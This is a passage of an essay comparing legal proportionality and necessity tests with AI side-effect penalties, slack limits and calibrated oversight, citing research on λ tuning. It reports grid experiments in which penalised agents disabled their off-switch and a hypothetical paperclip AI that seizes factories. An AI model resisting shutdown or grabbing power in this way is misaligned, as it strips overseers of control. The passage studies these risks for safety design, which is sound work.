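American courts have no separate balancing step, so if they exclude a less effective alternative from the search for less restrictive means, they may never consider it. Fallon (2007), in *Strict Judicial Scrutiny*, argues that they should include such alternatives, at least when a law can reduce a risk but not remove it. In his view, judges should then ask whether the law's benefits justify its costs, given alternatives that would intrude less on the right but also achieve less.

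Fallon gives the example of a broad restriction meant to prevent a terrorist attack, where no narrower rule would reduce the danger as much. The restriction is "necessary" in that sense, but it also burdens many people who pose no threat. Fallon found it astonishing that after about forty years of strict scrutiny, the Supreme Court had not settled whether such a law could stand.

Fallon recommends a way to read the test, and he doesn't think courts apply it consistently. He finds three versions in the cases. In the first, the government may infringe a right only to avert a catastrophe or something close to it. In the second, judges use the test to expose an improper motive. In the third, they weigh the interests, slightly favouring the right. Fallon thinks individual justices vary the test according to how important they consider the right.

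His reading fits the *Playboy* case well. The justices could have admitted that blocking on request was less effective than a general restriction and then asked whether the extra protection was worth the burden on adults.

### Five options and one penalty weight

An invented example shows how these legal tests compare with an impact penalty. A city wants residents to be able to sleep despite street musicians outside. It scores four rules, and doing nothing, for success and for intrusion on the musicians. The last three columns show each option's total, success minus λ times intrusion, for three values of the penalty weight λ.

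| Option | Success | Intrusion | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ban street music at all hours | 10 | 8 | 9.2 | 2 | −70 |
| B: ban it at night | 10 | 5 | **9.5** | 5 | −40 |
| C: limit the volume at night | 9 | 1 | 8.9 | **8** | −1 |
| D: limit the volume at night, but exempt drummers | 5 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | −3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Strict necessity rules out A, because B lets residents sleep just as well and restricts the musicians less. It allows B even though C is less intrusive, because C is slightly less effective. Moderate necessity rules out B in favor of C, because C achieves nine-tenths of B's success with a fifth of the intrusion.

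Whether C survives then depends on how judges use McLachlin's formula. If they treat half the success as "real and substantial" and ask only whether a milder option exists, C fails because D is milder. The city would then have to give up 4 points of success to reduce the intrusion by 0.2. If judges instead weigh the lost success against the reduced intrusion, as Bilchitz proposes, C survives.

An agent with an impact penalty picks B when λ is below 0.25. Moving from B to C gives up 1 point of success and removes 4 points of intrusion, so the agent picks C when λ is between 0.25 and 9. Above 9, the penalty exceeds C's success and the agent does nothing.

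No value of λ makes the agent pick D. D has a higher total than C only when λ is above 20, and doing nothing is then better than both. If the city enforced C on four nights out of five and did nothing on the fifth, its average intrusion would be 0.8, the same as D's, but its average success would be 7.2 instead of 5. An agent with this kind of penalty never picks an option that a mixture of other options beats. By contrast, an agent told to find the least intrusive option with a success of at least 5 would pick D.

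With a small λ, the agent therefore takes the mildest of the most successful options, the only one of them that strict necessity would allow. But strict necessity only lets a court veto a measure, and a legislature can still choose C or D if it accepts less success. The agent has no such choice, because the penalty determines which option it takes.

Using a larger λ is a form of balancing, with λ corresponding to *w*. Between 0.25 and 9, it gives the same answer as a moderate necessity test in which judges weigh the loss against the gain. Above 9, the result resembles a judgment that even the best available measure does too much harm for what it achieves. The agent uses the same weight when it compares two active options and when it compares one of them with doing nothing. A court should arguably do so too, because it would be odd to give a musician's freedom much less weight when deciding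 whether the city needs any rule than when comparing two rules.

How small λ must be depends on the other options. If C achieved 9.99 instead of 9, the agent would switch to it as soon as λ passed 0.0025. A designer who doesn't know the options in advance can't be sure that any positive λ is small enough to stop the agent from giving up a little success.

### An allowance for lost performance

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses a limit instead of a weight. The designer sets how much expected task reward the agent may give up, an amount called the slack (δ). The agent then follows the policy within this limit that has the fewest or mildest side effects.

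In the street-music example, the agent picks B with an allowance of 0, C with an allowance of 1, and D with an allowance of 5. Strict necessity corresponds to an allowance of 0, and McLachlin's formula, read as a simple threshold, corresponds to a larger one.

Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer a limit partly because they assume that the task comes first. A limit also spares the designer from converting between units. In one of their examples, a robot pushes a box across a room and may dirty a rug. The task reward depends on time, while the damage is the cost of cleaning the rug. With a weight, the designer has to decide how many seconds a clean rug is worth, and tuning that weight doesn't guarantee how well the robot will do its task.

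The agent applies the allowance one action at a time. In each state, it keeps only the actions whose task value is within (1 − γ) · δ of the best one, where γ is the discount factor. From these it chooses the action that leads to the least damage. If it gives up the full amount at every step, the discounted losses add up to

(1 − γ) · δ · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ,

so it never exceeds the allowance. With γ at 0.95 and an allowance of 2, it may give up 0.1 at each step.

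The researchers also show how to calculate the smallest allowance that would prevent all the damage. The agent plans the task once as usual and once with every harmful action disabled, and the difference in expected reward is the allowance it needs. If the shortest route over the rug takes 10 seconds and the shortest route around it takes 12, the allowance is 2 seconds. If the rug covers the whole floor, the agent can't do the task without harmful actions, and the user has to choose a limit.

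In tests with the box and with a simulated car that could splash pedestrians, the calculated allowance was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task, so the researchers used 15% in the cases where some damage was unavoidable. They also compared their agent with one that used a weighted penalty, when both had to learn from feedback which actions did damage. The agent with the weighted penalty did poorly, but when the researchers gave it perfect knowledge of the damage, it sometimes did about as well as an ideal agent. This suggests that a limit works better when knowledge of the damage is rough, although the researchers had to adapt the weighted penalty to their setting to test it.

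One weakness of the allowance, which Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agent will use all of it for even a tiny reduction in damage. They describe an agent that avoids all side effects by giving up half of its best possible reward. If it gave up only a quarter, the remaining damage would carry a penalty of 3. The user might well prefer that option, but the agent won't choose it if its allowance is one half. The agent in the street-music example would choose D over C for the same reason.

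A weighted penalty has the opposite problem, because the agent may abandon the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, so putting the task first is reasonable. An agent that could injure somebody would need a different order of priorities.

### Why the penalty weight is hard to set

The agent ignores the damage if λ is too small and does too little of its job if λ is too large. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ also has to convert the units of the deviation measure into units of reward. A designer who switches from counting broken vases to measuring lost reachability therefore has to choose λ again, even if their view of broken vases hasn't changed.

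Turner and colleagues interpret λ as expressing how strongly the designer suspects that the reward is wrong. Lindner and colleagues add that λ can also stand for a ceiling on damage. For a given ceiling, there may be a value of λ at which the penalised agent behaves exactly as an agent with that ceiling would. A designer could then start from the ceiling, which is easier to discuss. But such a value doesn't always exist. In the street-music example, the best option under an intrusion ceiling of 0.8 is D, and no λ selects it.

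A designer can start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the range of useful values can be very narrow and hard to find safely. Lindner and colleagues explain that lowering λ in fixed steps may skip that range, so that the agent goes from doing nothing to behaving dangerously.

Suppose a paperclip-making AI has a modest plan that scores 10 for success and 4 for impact, and a plan to take over a country's factories that scores 100 for success and 44 for impact. The modest plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below 2.5, and the takeover beats the modest plan if λ is below 2.25. If a designer starts λ at 5 and lowers it by 1 at a time, the AI will do nothing at 5, 4 and 3, then take over the factories at 2.

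Armstrong and Levinstein's cap on the task reward would help in this case. With success capped at 10, the takeover earns no more than the modest plan and has a larger impact, so any λ between 0 and 2.5 works. Like strict necessity, the cap gives the AI no credit for achieving more than the designer needs.

Lindner and colleagues describe a further problem that a cap wouldn't solve. Small causes can have large and unpredictable effects, as in the story of the voter's breakfast. If an agent can predict such effects, almost any λ would keep it from acting at all, while a λ low enough to let it act might also let it do real damage.

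### Adjusting the weight to a target

Overman and Bayati avoid choosing λ in advance. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (May 2026), the penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between the scores the overseers give it and the scores they give a cautious fallback, such as handing the decision to somebody else. The designer chooses a target α, the average rate of violations they will tolerate. After each action, the system observes the loss ℓ, which is 0 if nothing went wrong and up to 1 if something did, and updates the weight:

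λ_new = λ_old + η · (ℓ − α).

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. With η at 0.1 and a target of 10%, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a safe action lowers it by 0.01. One violation cancels out nine safe actions, so λ has no net change when one action in ten is a violation.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let λ* be a weight so high that the agent always takes the fallback, which by assumption does no harm. Once λ passes λ*, the agent commits no more violations and λ starts to fall again, so λ can never rise far above λ*. Since only violations push λ up, this limits how many there can be. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss after *n* actions is at most

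α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*.

With λ* at 1, λ₀ at 0 and η at 0.1, the extra term is 11/*n*, which allows 11 percentage points above the target after 100 actions and about 1 point after 1,000. The guarantee holds no matter how the situations change, but it assumes that the overseers score every action other than the fallback at least slightly differently from the fallback. If they can barely tell a harmful action from the fallback, λ has to become very large before it makes a difference.

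Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games and scored the available actions for their likely reward. Five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The fallback was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The table shows averages over ten 100-step runs in each of two games.

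| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | *Pendragon Rising*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

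The violation rates were close to the targets. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a target of 15% committed far fewer violations than the unrestrained agent and earned about the same reward, so many of the unrestrained agent's violations had evidently gained it nothing. In *Pendragon Rising*, the agent with the same target earned about a fifth less than the unrestrained agent. Rewards varied a good deal between runs, so the small differences between neighbouring targets may not mean much.

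The results also show why a fixed weight is risky. With a target of 15%, the highest λ the agent reached averaged 0.49 in the first game and 0.71 in the second. A designer who tuned λ on one game would probably have the wrong value for the other.

The table includes only avoidable violations. The researchers counted how many violations an action involved and subtracted the number for the mildest action available. If every option involved a lie, that lie wasn't counted against the agent. The 0% for the agent that always took the fallback therefore doesn't mean that it never harmed anyone. The measure resembles a necessity test but is stricter than any court's, because the agent's action is compared with the mildest one even if that would achieve nothing. Another Claude Sonnet 4.5 model identified the violations, so the rates also depend on its judgment.

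A separate experiment compared an adjustable λ with a fixed one. An agent crossed a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In example runs of 70 steps, the agent with λ fixed at 0.2 caused 88 units of harm in summer and 19 in winter. The agent with an adjustable λ caused 61 in summer but 55 in winter, because it took more risks when there was less danger. It also spent less time standing still.

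Overman and Bayati consider the winter result the right trade-off because the agent explored almost twice as many squares. But it caused more total harm over the two runs, 116 units against 107. The system lowers λ after every safe action, so it tends to use up its permitted violations, much as Saisubramanian and colleagues' agent uses up its allowance.

A target rate of violations is harder to accept when they infringe somebody's rights. A court wouldn't let the police search one home in twenty without good reason just because they had behaved properly in the other nineteen. The method offsets harm to one person with greater care toward the next, which does nothing for the first. Overman and Bayati also say that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, and that such risks need a separate check on each action.

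### Do rights and public aims share a scale?

All the calculations above express success and intrusion as numbers, and most of them trade one against the other. In *Total Freedom*, Tsakyrakis argues that courts have no common measure for such a trade. He compares proportionality to utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most overall welfare. Utilitarians have struggled to find a single unit for everything that matters. His earlier paper, *Proportionality*, calls proportionality "a misguided quest for precision and objectivity".

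Tsakyrakis also rejects the idea that courts should optimise freedom. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a rule against driving uptown on Lexington Avenue in New York. If freedom is a quantity to optimise, the rule reduces it. If a study then found that traffic would flow better with the street running the other way, the rule would have restricted drivers for no good reason, but nobody would call it a human rights violation. For Tsakyrakis, a restriction violates a right when it denies a person's dignity, for example by treating their way of life as worthless, and the amount of freedom lost doesn't determine whether it does so. Bilchitz shares his doubts about the word "optimisation" but thinks judges can still decide which feasible measure is best.

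Alexy replies that balancing gives moral argument a structure and doesn't replace it. Judges need moral reasons to decide, for instance, whether calling somebody a "cripple" is a serious or minor insult. Tsakyrakis accepts that grading involves some moral reasoning, but says it is still unclear what the grades measure. Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, two legal scholars who defended Alexy's approach in 2012, argue that judges can compare without a common unit. Judges need only grade the interference with the right and the importance of the aim, on a scale like Alexy's, and give reasons for each grade.

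This reply works well for lopsided cases. Strict necessity needs no common scale, because B is less intrusive than A and equally successful. Choosing C over B does need an exchange rate, but anyone who sets λ between 0.25 and 9, a 36-fold range, will make the same choice. People can therefore disagree widely about the value of street music and still agree on the volume limit. The reply is weaker when both interests are serious. In *Beit Sourik*, a little less security could have meant more deaths, and the judges couldn't have worked out where to put the barrier by grading both interests as serious.

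An AI agent that uses λ needs more than a ranking of the options by intrusion. If the scores in the table were only a ranking, the designer could change B's score from 5 to 2, which is still between C's 1 and A's 8. But the agent would then prefer B to C until λ reached 1 instead of 0.25. With the allowance method, when the outcomes are certain, the agent only needs the ranking and the amount of success each option gives up. The designer still makes a value judgment in setting the allowance, but doesn't have to express intrusion in units of success.

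None of these methods addresses Tsakyrakis's objection that some things should not be weighed at all. In *Smith and Grady v United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found that the British armed forces had violated the rights of service members discharged for being gay. The government's aim was to keep the forces effective. Allowing gay people to serve under a code of conduct might have caused some friction, but largely because other soldiers were prejudiced. A simple success score would count that friction against the code of conduct. Tsakyrakis thinks the judges relied on a moral argument that their language of balancing concealed.

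### Making the exchange explicit

After an AI agent discards every plan that is more intrusive than an equally successful one, it could show a person how much intrusion each further gain in success would add. In the street-music example, moving from C to B gains 1 point of success and adds 4 points of intrusion. Most people would find this trade-off easier to judge than a value for λ. For harms that nobody should trade for a better result, the designer could set a fixed limit on each action instead of a weight or a target rate.

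Judges could also use a break-even point. They can't measure *w*, but they can say how much extra security would have justified the army's route, or how many more children a broadcasting restriction would have to protect to be justified. The next government would then know what it has to show.

Legislatures could adopt a similar allowance. A law on street noise might require a city to choose a milder rule whenever that rule would still achieve nine-tenths of the stricter rule's noise reduction. To avoid the weakness in Saisubramanian and colleagues' method, the law should also require that the milder rule make a real difference to musicians. Otherwise a city might have to give up a tenth of the noise reduction just to let them play one decibel louder.

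## Whose interests count, and do all changes count?

Any score for intrusion leaves something out. Courts that apply the necessity test count restrictions on people's rights. A general impact penalty counts changes in the agent's surroundings, or in what the agent could still do there, regardless of who is affected.

The legal test and a side-effect penalty can give opposite results for the same act. If a city fells an old tree on its own land, it probably restricts nobody's rights, so a court has nothing to test. An agent with a relative reachability penalty would lose reward for felling the tree, because it could never again reach a state in which the tree stands. A household robot that reads a diary and puts it back would incur almost no penalty, because the room looks the same as before. A police officer who did the same would interfere with the owner's privacy and need to justify it.

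### Toxic waste and harmless waste

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the trouble with counting every change alike using an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to how much the plant produces. Several reactions make the product, each with different waste, and the designer doesn't know them all. The system also incurs a penalty based on the mass of waste the plant releases compared with an idle plant.

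Suppose two of the reactions each earn 100 points a day. One releases 1 tonne of a toxic compound and the other 5 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per tonne, the toxic reaction scores 100 − λ and the harmless one 100 − 5λ. The agent therefore chooses the toxic reaction for any λ between 0 and 100 and shuts the plant above 100, so no value of λ makes it choose the harmless one.

A court would distinguish the toxin from the oxygen because only the toxin threatens the neighbours' health. But this kind of legal protection applies only where rights are at stake. If the toxin killed only insects in a marsh that nobody owned, there might be no infringement for the necessity test to weigh, though the penalty on waste would still give the agent some reason to hold back.

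The obvious fix is to weight the changes, for example by counting each tonne of the toxin a hundred times and each tonne of oxygen not at all. Attainable utility allows something similar, since the designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value. As with weighting states in relative reachability, this brings back the work of specifying what matters, and Lindner and colleagues consider how to do that an open problem.

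Turner and colleagues suggest a way to save some of that work. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep what it learned about each job as an auxiliary goal for a more ambitious job. The agent would then incur a penalty for disturbing vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, without anyone listing each kind of damage. They did not test this, and it would help the chemical plant only if an earlier job had involved toxic waste.

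### Burdens on other people

The necessity test has a different weakness. A court compares measures by how much they restrict the right that the challenger relies on, so it can overlook the burdens an alternative places on other people. The law professor Eugene Volokh raises this problem in *When "less restrictive means" are more restrictive of other interests*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. His example is *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising the price of alcohol. The justices reasoned partly that the state could reduce alcohol abuse without restricting speech, through taxes, minimum prices or a cap on how much anyone could buy. But taxes and minimum prices would burden the poor much more than the rich. A cap would limit everyone's freedom to buy and require the state to track each customer's purchases.

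Volokh doesn't conclude that the justices got the case wrong, since he allows that burdens on speech may be categorically worse than burdens on these other interests. That ranking gives speech so much weight that no loss of money or privacy could outweigh it. If a court doesn't accept the ranking, the result depends on who sues. A shop that wants to advertise can invoke free speech, while a poor customer who challenged the tax would almost certainly get only the most permissive level of scrutiny.

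Germany's Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, has given a partial answer. In 2010 it reviewed a law that made telecommunications companies store their customers' connection data, and it considered whether a measure less burdensome for the companies would work. Its *Data retention unconstitutional in its present form* records that the judges rejected storage by the state, partly because it would put the secrecy of the customers' communications at risk. They also held that paying the companies from public funds would not be a milder means, since it would only shift the cost. The court struck the law down on other grounds. Its rule about costs would exclude a subsidy as a milder means, but not a cap on alcohol purchases, which moves a burden from advertisers to drinkers that isn't mainly financial.

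The necessity test does take other people's interests into account, but usually as part of the law's aim. Coenen calls one law more restrictive than another if it treats at least one regulated party worse and none better. A stricter pollution law is therefore more restrictive, even if everyone except the polluters becomes freer to enjoy the outdoors. He stresses that he is only defining a term, not ranking anyone's interests. In the symbols used earlier, the neighbours' cleaner air raises *E*, the law's effectiveness, and the polluters' lost freedom raises *R*, the restriction. If a court asks only how well an alcohol tax works and how far it restricts speech, the burden on poor drinkers is counted in neither *E* nor *R*.

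### Laws that restrict too few people

Courts sometimes fault a law for restricting too little. Coenen collects American cases of this kind and explains the reasoning with a hypothetical. A city bans outdoor political rallies to keep its streets quiet, and no narrower ban would keep them as quiet. A court could still object that the city allows sports rallies. A ban on all rallies wouldn't help political speakers, who still couldn't hold theirs, yet its availability counts against the narrower law.

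In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on abusive expression that provoked anger on the basis of race, religion or certain other characteristics, because the city had not covered abuse on other subjects. A year later, in a case brought by followers of the Santeria religion, the Court struck down rules against the ritual killing of animals in Hialeah, Florida. The city claimed to be preventing cruelty and protecting public health, but it allowed fishing and the hunting of wild hogs and did nothing about hunters who brought their kill home.

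Coenen finds two reasons behind such decisions. A broader rule can show that the government had no need to single out one group. It can also raise doubts about the government's sincerity, because a council that really cared about noise would have dealt with football crowds too.

Coenen observes that this logic, taken to its conclusion, would permit only a rule that nobody may do anything anywhere. The courts don't apply it consistently. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on political campaigning at polling places that left other kinds of solicitation alone. The plurality found no evidence that candidates had used those other kinds to commit electoral abuses, and reasoned that the state had no duty to regulate a problem that didn't exist.

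An impact penalty that adds up changes can't reproduce the argument from equality. Extending a restriction to more people only adds to the sum, so the broader rule always scores worse. Suppose an agent has to reduce a building's electricity use on a winter evening. It can cut off the heating in one flat or turn it down by a degree in twenty flats. If the penalty counts the flats affected, the agent will cut off the one flat and put the whole burden on a single household.

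### What a person can still do

An American court may have to decide whether a law burdens a liberty enough to need a strong justification before it asks whether the government had a milder option. Girgis (2022), in *Defining “Substantial Burdens” on Religion and Other Liberties*, proposes a test for laws that burden a liberty without targeting it. Such a law imposes a substantial burden if it leaves a person no adequate alternative, meaning another way to pursue the interest behind the liberty to about the same degree and without much more hardship or expense. A court applying this test would examine what else the claimant could do, whereas under the necessity test it examines what other policies the government could adopt.

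He finds the idea in American cases on speech, travel and several other liberties. New York City once required bands in Central Park to use the city's sound system instead of their own. The bands could still reach their audience, so the rule did not trigger strict scrutiny. By contrast, a ban on all speech louder than a whisper would leave a speaker many volumes to choose from, such as twenty decibels or nineteen, but none would be adequate. Counting the remaining options would not show whether any of them was adequate.

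In religious cases, somebody has to decide whether one practice is as good as another, but American judges may not rule on theology. Girgis would accept the claimant's own answer if it is sincere, while the court would judge how much more burdensome the alternative is in other ways. A Catholic ticketed for speeding on the way to Mass can't plausibly claim that leaving home earlier would have been religiously worse, so the driver had an adequate alternative.

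The test would change the result in *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988). The Supreme Court let the government develop part of a forest that three Native American tribes had long used for religious purposes, even if the project would "virtually destroy" their ability to practise their religion. The majority treated this as the government managing its own land. Girgis assumes that the project would have prevented some specific religious practice, and thinks it placed a substantial burden on the tribes. The government could still have tried to justify that burden.

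### How close is this to attainable utility?

In both Girgis's account and the attainable utility approach, the loss of an option is measured by its effect on the goal it served. An attainable utility is the value of the best remaining way to pursue a goal. If an agent closes one route but leaves another that is just as good, that value stays the same and the penalty is zero. On this reasoning, the speed limit does not burden the churchgoer, who can leave home earlier and still get to Mass on time.

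The two accounts treat losses differently. Girgis counts the loss of unemployment benefit as a cost when a government denies it to somebody who refuses to work on the Sabbath. Discounted reachability measures only the number of steps needed to reach a state. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a state may be one step away and still require giving up a great deal of reward to reach, and they suggest adding a term for such losses.

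Girgis also compares the practice a law blocks with the best one still open, not the person's total opportunities before and after the law. If a prison rule takes up an hour of the day, a prisoner has less time for prayer, but that alone is not a substantial burden. An attainable utility penalty has no such threshold. Every delay lowers what the agent can achieve and adds a little to the penalty. A court that worked this way would have to hear claims about delays as minor as a red light.

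The biggest difference is whose abilities count. Attainable utility measures what the agent itself could still achieve. If a warehouse robot moves the first-aid kit from a low shelf to a high one, the penalty is small because the robot can fetch the kit about as easily as before, even though a worker in a wheelchair can no longer reach it.

In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, a person paces back and forth across the agent's path, and contact removes the person from the grid. Agents with the attainable utility penalty avoided the collision, but the penalty did not account for the person's own goals. It protected the person only because removing them would have changed how well the agent could do at its random goals, as pushing the crate into a corner would have in another test.

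A penalty based on random goals also gives no extra weight to what matters most to someone. Suppose it covers 1,000 equally attainable goals, one of which is to hold a ceremony in a particular forest. If a road makes the ceremony impossible and leaves the other 999 goals unaffected, the change is 0.1% of the total, even though the people who held the ceremony may have lost the centre of their religion.

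Both approaches leave out harm that takes away no ability. In *Bowen v. Roy* (1986), a father believed the government would rob his daughter's spirit by using a social security number to identify her. The Supreme Court found that this did not burden his religious exercise. Girgis agrees, because the number did not stop anyone from doing anything. An AI side-effect measure based on abilities would also count no harm, but anyone who shared the father's belief would think it left out the real harm.

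### Losses, gains and the off-switch

Relative reachability normally counts only losses, while attainable utility counts gains as well. Turner and colleagues admit that this looks confusing at first, since nobody minds an agent becoming better at what its designer really wants. They count gains because the designer may need to correct the agent, and an agent that earns reward only while running has a reason to avoid correction, for example by hiding in the factory.

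A penalty on losses alone does not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. Suppose that if the agent does nothing, somebody will switch it off, and it will then be able to achieve 0 on every auxiliary goal. If it disables the switch, it can still achieve an average of 0.7. The loss is max(0 − 0.7, 0), which is 0, so disabling the switch carries no penalty. A penalty on change in either direction would be based on |0 − 0.7|, or 0.7, which can be a large penalty. Penalizing both directions also gives the agent no reason to switch itself off early, because that would be a change too.

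Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an off-switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, and left it alone when either measure counted gains too. Turner and colleagues found the same contrast for attainable utility with a stepwise baseline and simulated idle steps.

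The protection depends on details of the set-up, so testing in only one grid could easily mislead a designer. With the starting-state baseline, every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried kept the agent from disabling the switch, probably because disabling it was irreversible. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent did disable it, unless λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues note that their result did not hold in another grid, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

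Penalising gains can also discourage improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the agent in the chemical plant finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its job. People would welcome this, but a penalty on every change would push the agent to leave the gas where it was. A penalty only on losses would allow the capture but give the agent no incentive to do it.

### Power that the state gains

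The necessity test mostly measures what people can no longer do, and it does not separately count what officials can newly do. Suppose two emergency laws each ban gatherings of more than fifty people for a month, but one also lets a minister extend the ban by decree. On the first day, people have lost the same freedom under both laws, so a judge who compared only present restrictions would rate them equally. A measure that counted gains would rate them differently, because the second law lets the minister do alone what used to require a vote in parliament.

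Privacy law has something close to a counterpart. Recording every car's number plate stops nobody from driving, but European courts can treat storing personal data as an interference with a right even if no official ever looks at it. The state's gain in knowledge then counts as a loss for the driver. The German judgment on GPS tracking went further and ruled out surveillance complete enough to build a full profile of a person.

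Other powers might not restrict anyone until officials use them. Constitutions control these powers mainly through separate rules, such as the division of powers between parliament, government and courts. Such a rule can stop a government from removing judges' power to review its emergency measures. Removing that power is perhaps the nearest legal equivalent of disabling an off-switch. But these rules usually determine who may hold a power, not whether a narrower power would have been enough.

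### Counting people's losses and the agent's gains

AI designers don't have to treat gains and losses in the same way for everyone. They could penalise losses to people and gains to the agent:

*d* = Σ *wᵢⱼ* · max(*Vᵢⱼ*(*b*) − *Vᵢⱼ*(*s′*), 0) + κ · Σ max(*Qₖ*(*s′*) − *Qₖ*(*b*), 0).

Here *Vᵢⱼ* is how well person *j* could pursue goal *i*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of that goal, *Qₖ* is how well the agent could pursue its own auxiliary goal *k*, and κ sets how heavily the agent's gains count. Moving the first-aid kit out of reach or disabling the off-switch would now carry a penalty. Releasing oxygen would not, and neither would capturing carbon dioxide, unless it also made the agent more powerful.

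The method would require a model of what other people can do, which is much harder to build than a model of the agent's own abilities. Tong and colleagues took a step towards this by scoring a trapped person's prospects, but they used random goals. Following Girgis's approach, a designer could ask people which alternatives they would accept as equally good. Some would exaggerate, so the designer would need something like a court's check on sincerity, which compares a claim with what the person has said and done before. The formula also leaves out the insects in the marsh, so a designer might keep a small general penalty for changes that affect nobody's goals.

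Adding up losses across people would still let an agent put the whole burden on one household. A limit on how much any one person may lose would prevent that. In the heating example, the agent would then have to turn twenty thermostats down by one degree each.

Judges could borrow the habit of looking at everything a measure changes. When a challenger proposes an alternative, the court could ask who would be worse off under it, as the German judges did when they considered the phone companies' customers. It could also apply the necessity test to each new power in a law, separately from the restrictions. The government in the emergency example would then have to explain why the minister needed to extend the ban by decree when parliament could vote on it again after a month.

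## Who must find the milder alternative and show that it works?

A court can compare a measure only with alternatives that somebody has thought of, and often nobody knows how well those would work. The result of the necessity test can therefore depend on who must name the alternative, who must supply the evidence, and who loses if the evidence is missing.

### Filters or age screens?

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), web publishers and free speech groups challenged the Child Online Protection Act. Under the act, anyone who knowingly posted material harmful to minors for commercial purposes faced a $50,000 fine and six months in prison. Publishers had a defence if they required visitors to provide a credit card or other proof of age. The challengers proposed filtering software on home computers as a milder alternative.

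Once the challengers had named a plausible alternative, the government had to prove that the alternative would work less well than the act. The challengers did not have to show that filters worked better, and the government could not win just by pointing out that filters had flaws. Neither side had given the trial court figures on how often filters let pornography through or blocked innocent pages. Because the government had the burden of proof, the lack of figures counted against it.

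The limited evidence favoured filters. A commission created by Congress had scored them at 7.4 or 6.5 for effectiveness, depending on where they ran, against 5.9 for adult identification and 5.5 for credit card checks. The justices voted five to four to keep the act on hold until a full trial. The trial court's findings were five years old, and the majority wanted both sides to update them.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, objected that parents could already buy filters, so relying on filters meant doing nothing, which is always less restrictive than passing a law. He asked what age screens would add to the filters already available. The majority answered that almost any restriction could pass such a test, since most restrictions add something.

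The choice of comparison can change the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that filters would stop 70% of children's visits to pornographic sites and age screens would stop 55%. The majority compares filters with screens, so the act fails because filters stop more visits. Breyer compares filters alone with filters and screens together. If the two work independently, together they would stop 1 − 0.3 × 0.45, or 86.5%, of visits. The act then adds 16.5 percentage points, and the judges still have to decide whether that justifies the burden on adults.

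The majority also said that Congress could do more to encourage filters. Breyer replied that almost any alternative becomes effective with enough money. For example, the government could give every family a free computer with a filter installed and hire staff to train the parents. He thought the Constitution could not require a government to disprove such "magic solutions".

Breyer quoted Justice Blackmun's complaint that a judge can almost always imagine something milder. Blackmun made it in *Illinois State Board of Elections v. Socialist Workers Party*. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, Illinois required new parties and independent candidates to collect more signatures to get on the ballot in Chicago than for a state election. The Court struck the rule down, and Blackmun agreed with the result. Finding a milder alternative took little imagination there,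 because the state already used one for larger elections. His complaint has more force against alternatives that nobody has tried or priced.

### Burdens on the challenger and deference to the legislature

Some Israeli judges have put the burden on the challenger instead. In a 1990s case quoted by Bilchitz, Justice Goldberg wrote that the challenger must show a "specific, clear alternative" that serves the law's purpose and infringes the right significantly less. This largely answers Blackmun's objection, since vague possibilities and tiny improvements no longer count. But it also means that the law stands when evidence is missing, even though the government is usually better able to collect that evidence.

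Bilchitz objects that a constitution that protects rights should presume against limiting them. He also worries that judges who start from the opposite presumption will skip the comparison unless a challenger presents convincing evidence.

Courts in Germany and Canada do not shift the burden, but they often defer to the legislature's judgment. In a 1994 case about cannabis, Germany's Constitutional Court said it could only review the legislature's view of what was necessary to a limited extent. The extent depended on the subject, whether the judges could form a clear enough view, and the interests at stake.

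There is a good argument for some leniency. The legal scholar Sujit Choudhry points out that governments often have to rely on approximations, comparisons and educated guesses. Without a large experiment, nobody could have proved in advance how a cannabis ban would compare with a milder law.

Bilchitz thinks that if the test is too strict for any government to pass, judges should change it rather than defer. Deferring lets the body that made the law decide whether the law was justified. The German criteria also give judges no way to tell which subjects call for deference, so judges may defer most in the controversial cases where people most need protection.

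Bilchitz objects similarly to courts that keep a strict test but accept weak evidence that the government has met it. Such a court says there must be no milder measure, but in practice it requires less, so neither side can tell what its evidence has to prove. He would rather courts relax the test openly, by adopting moderate necessity, and then examine the evidence properly.

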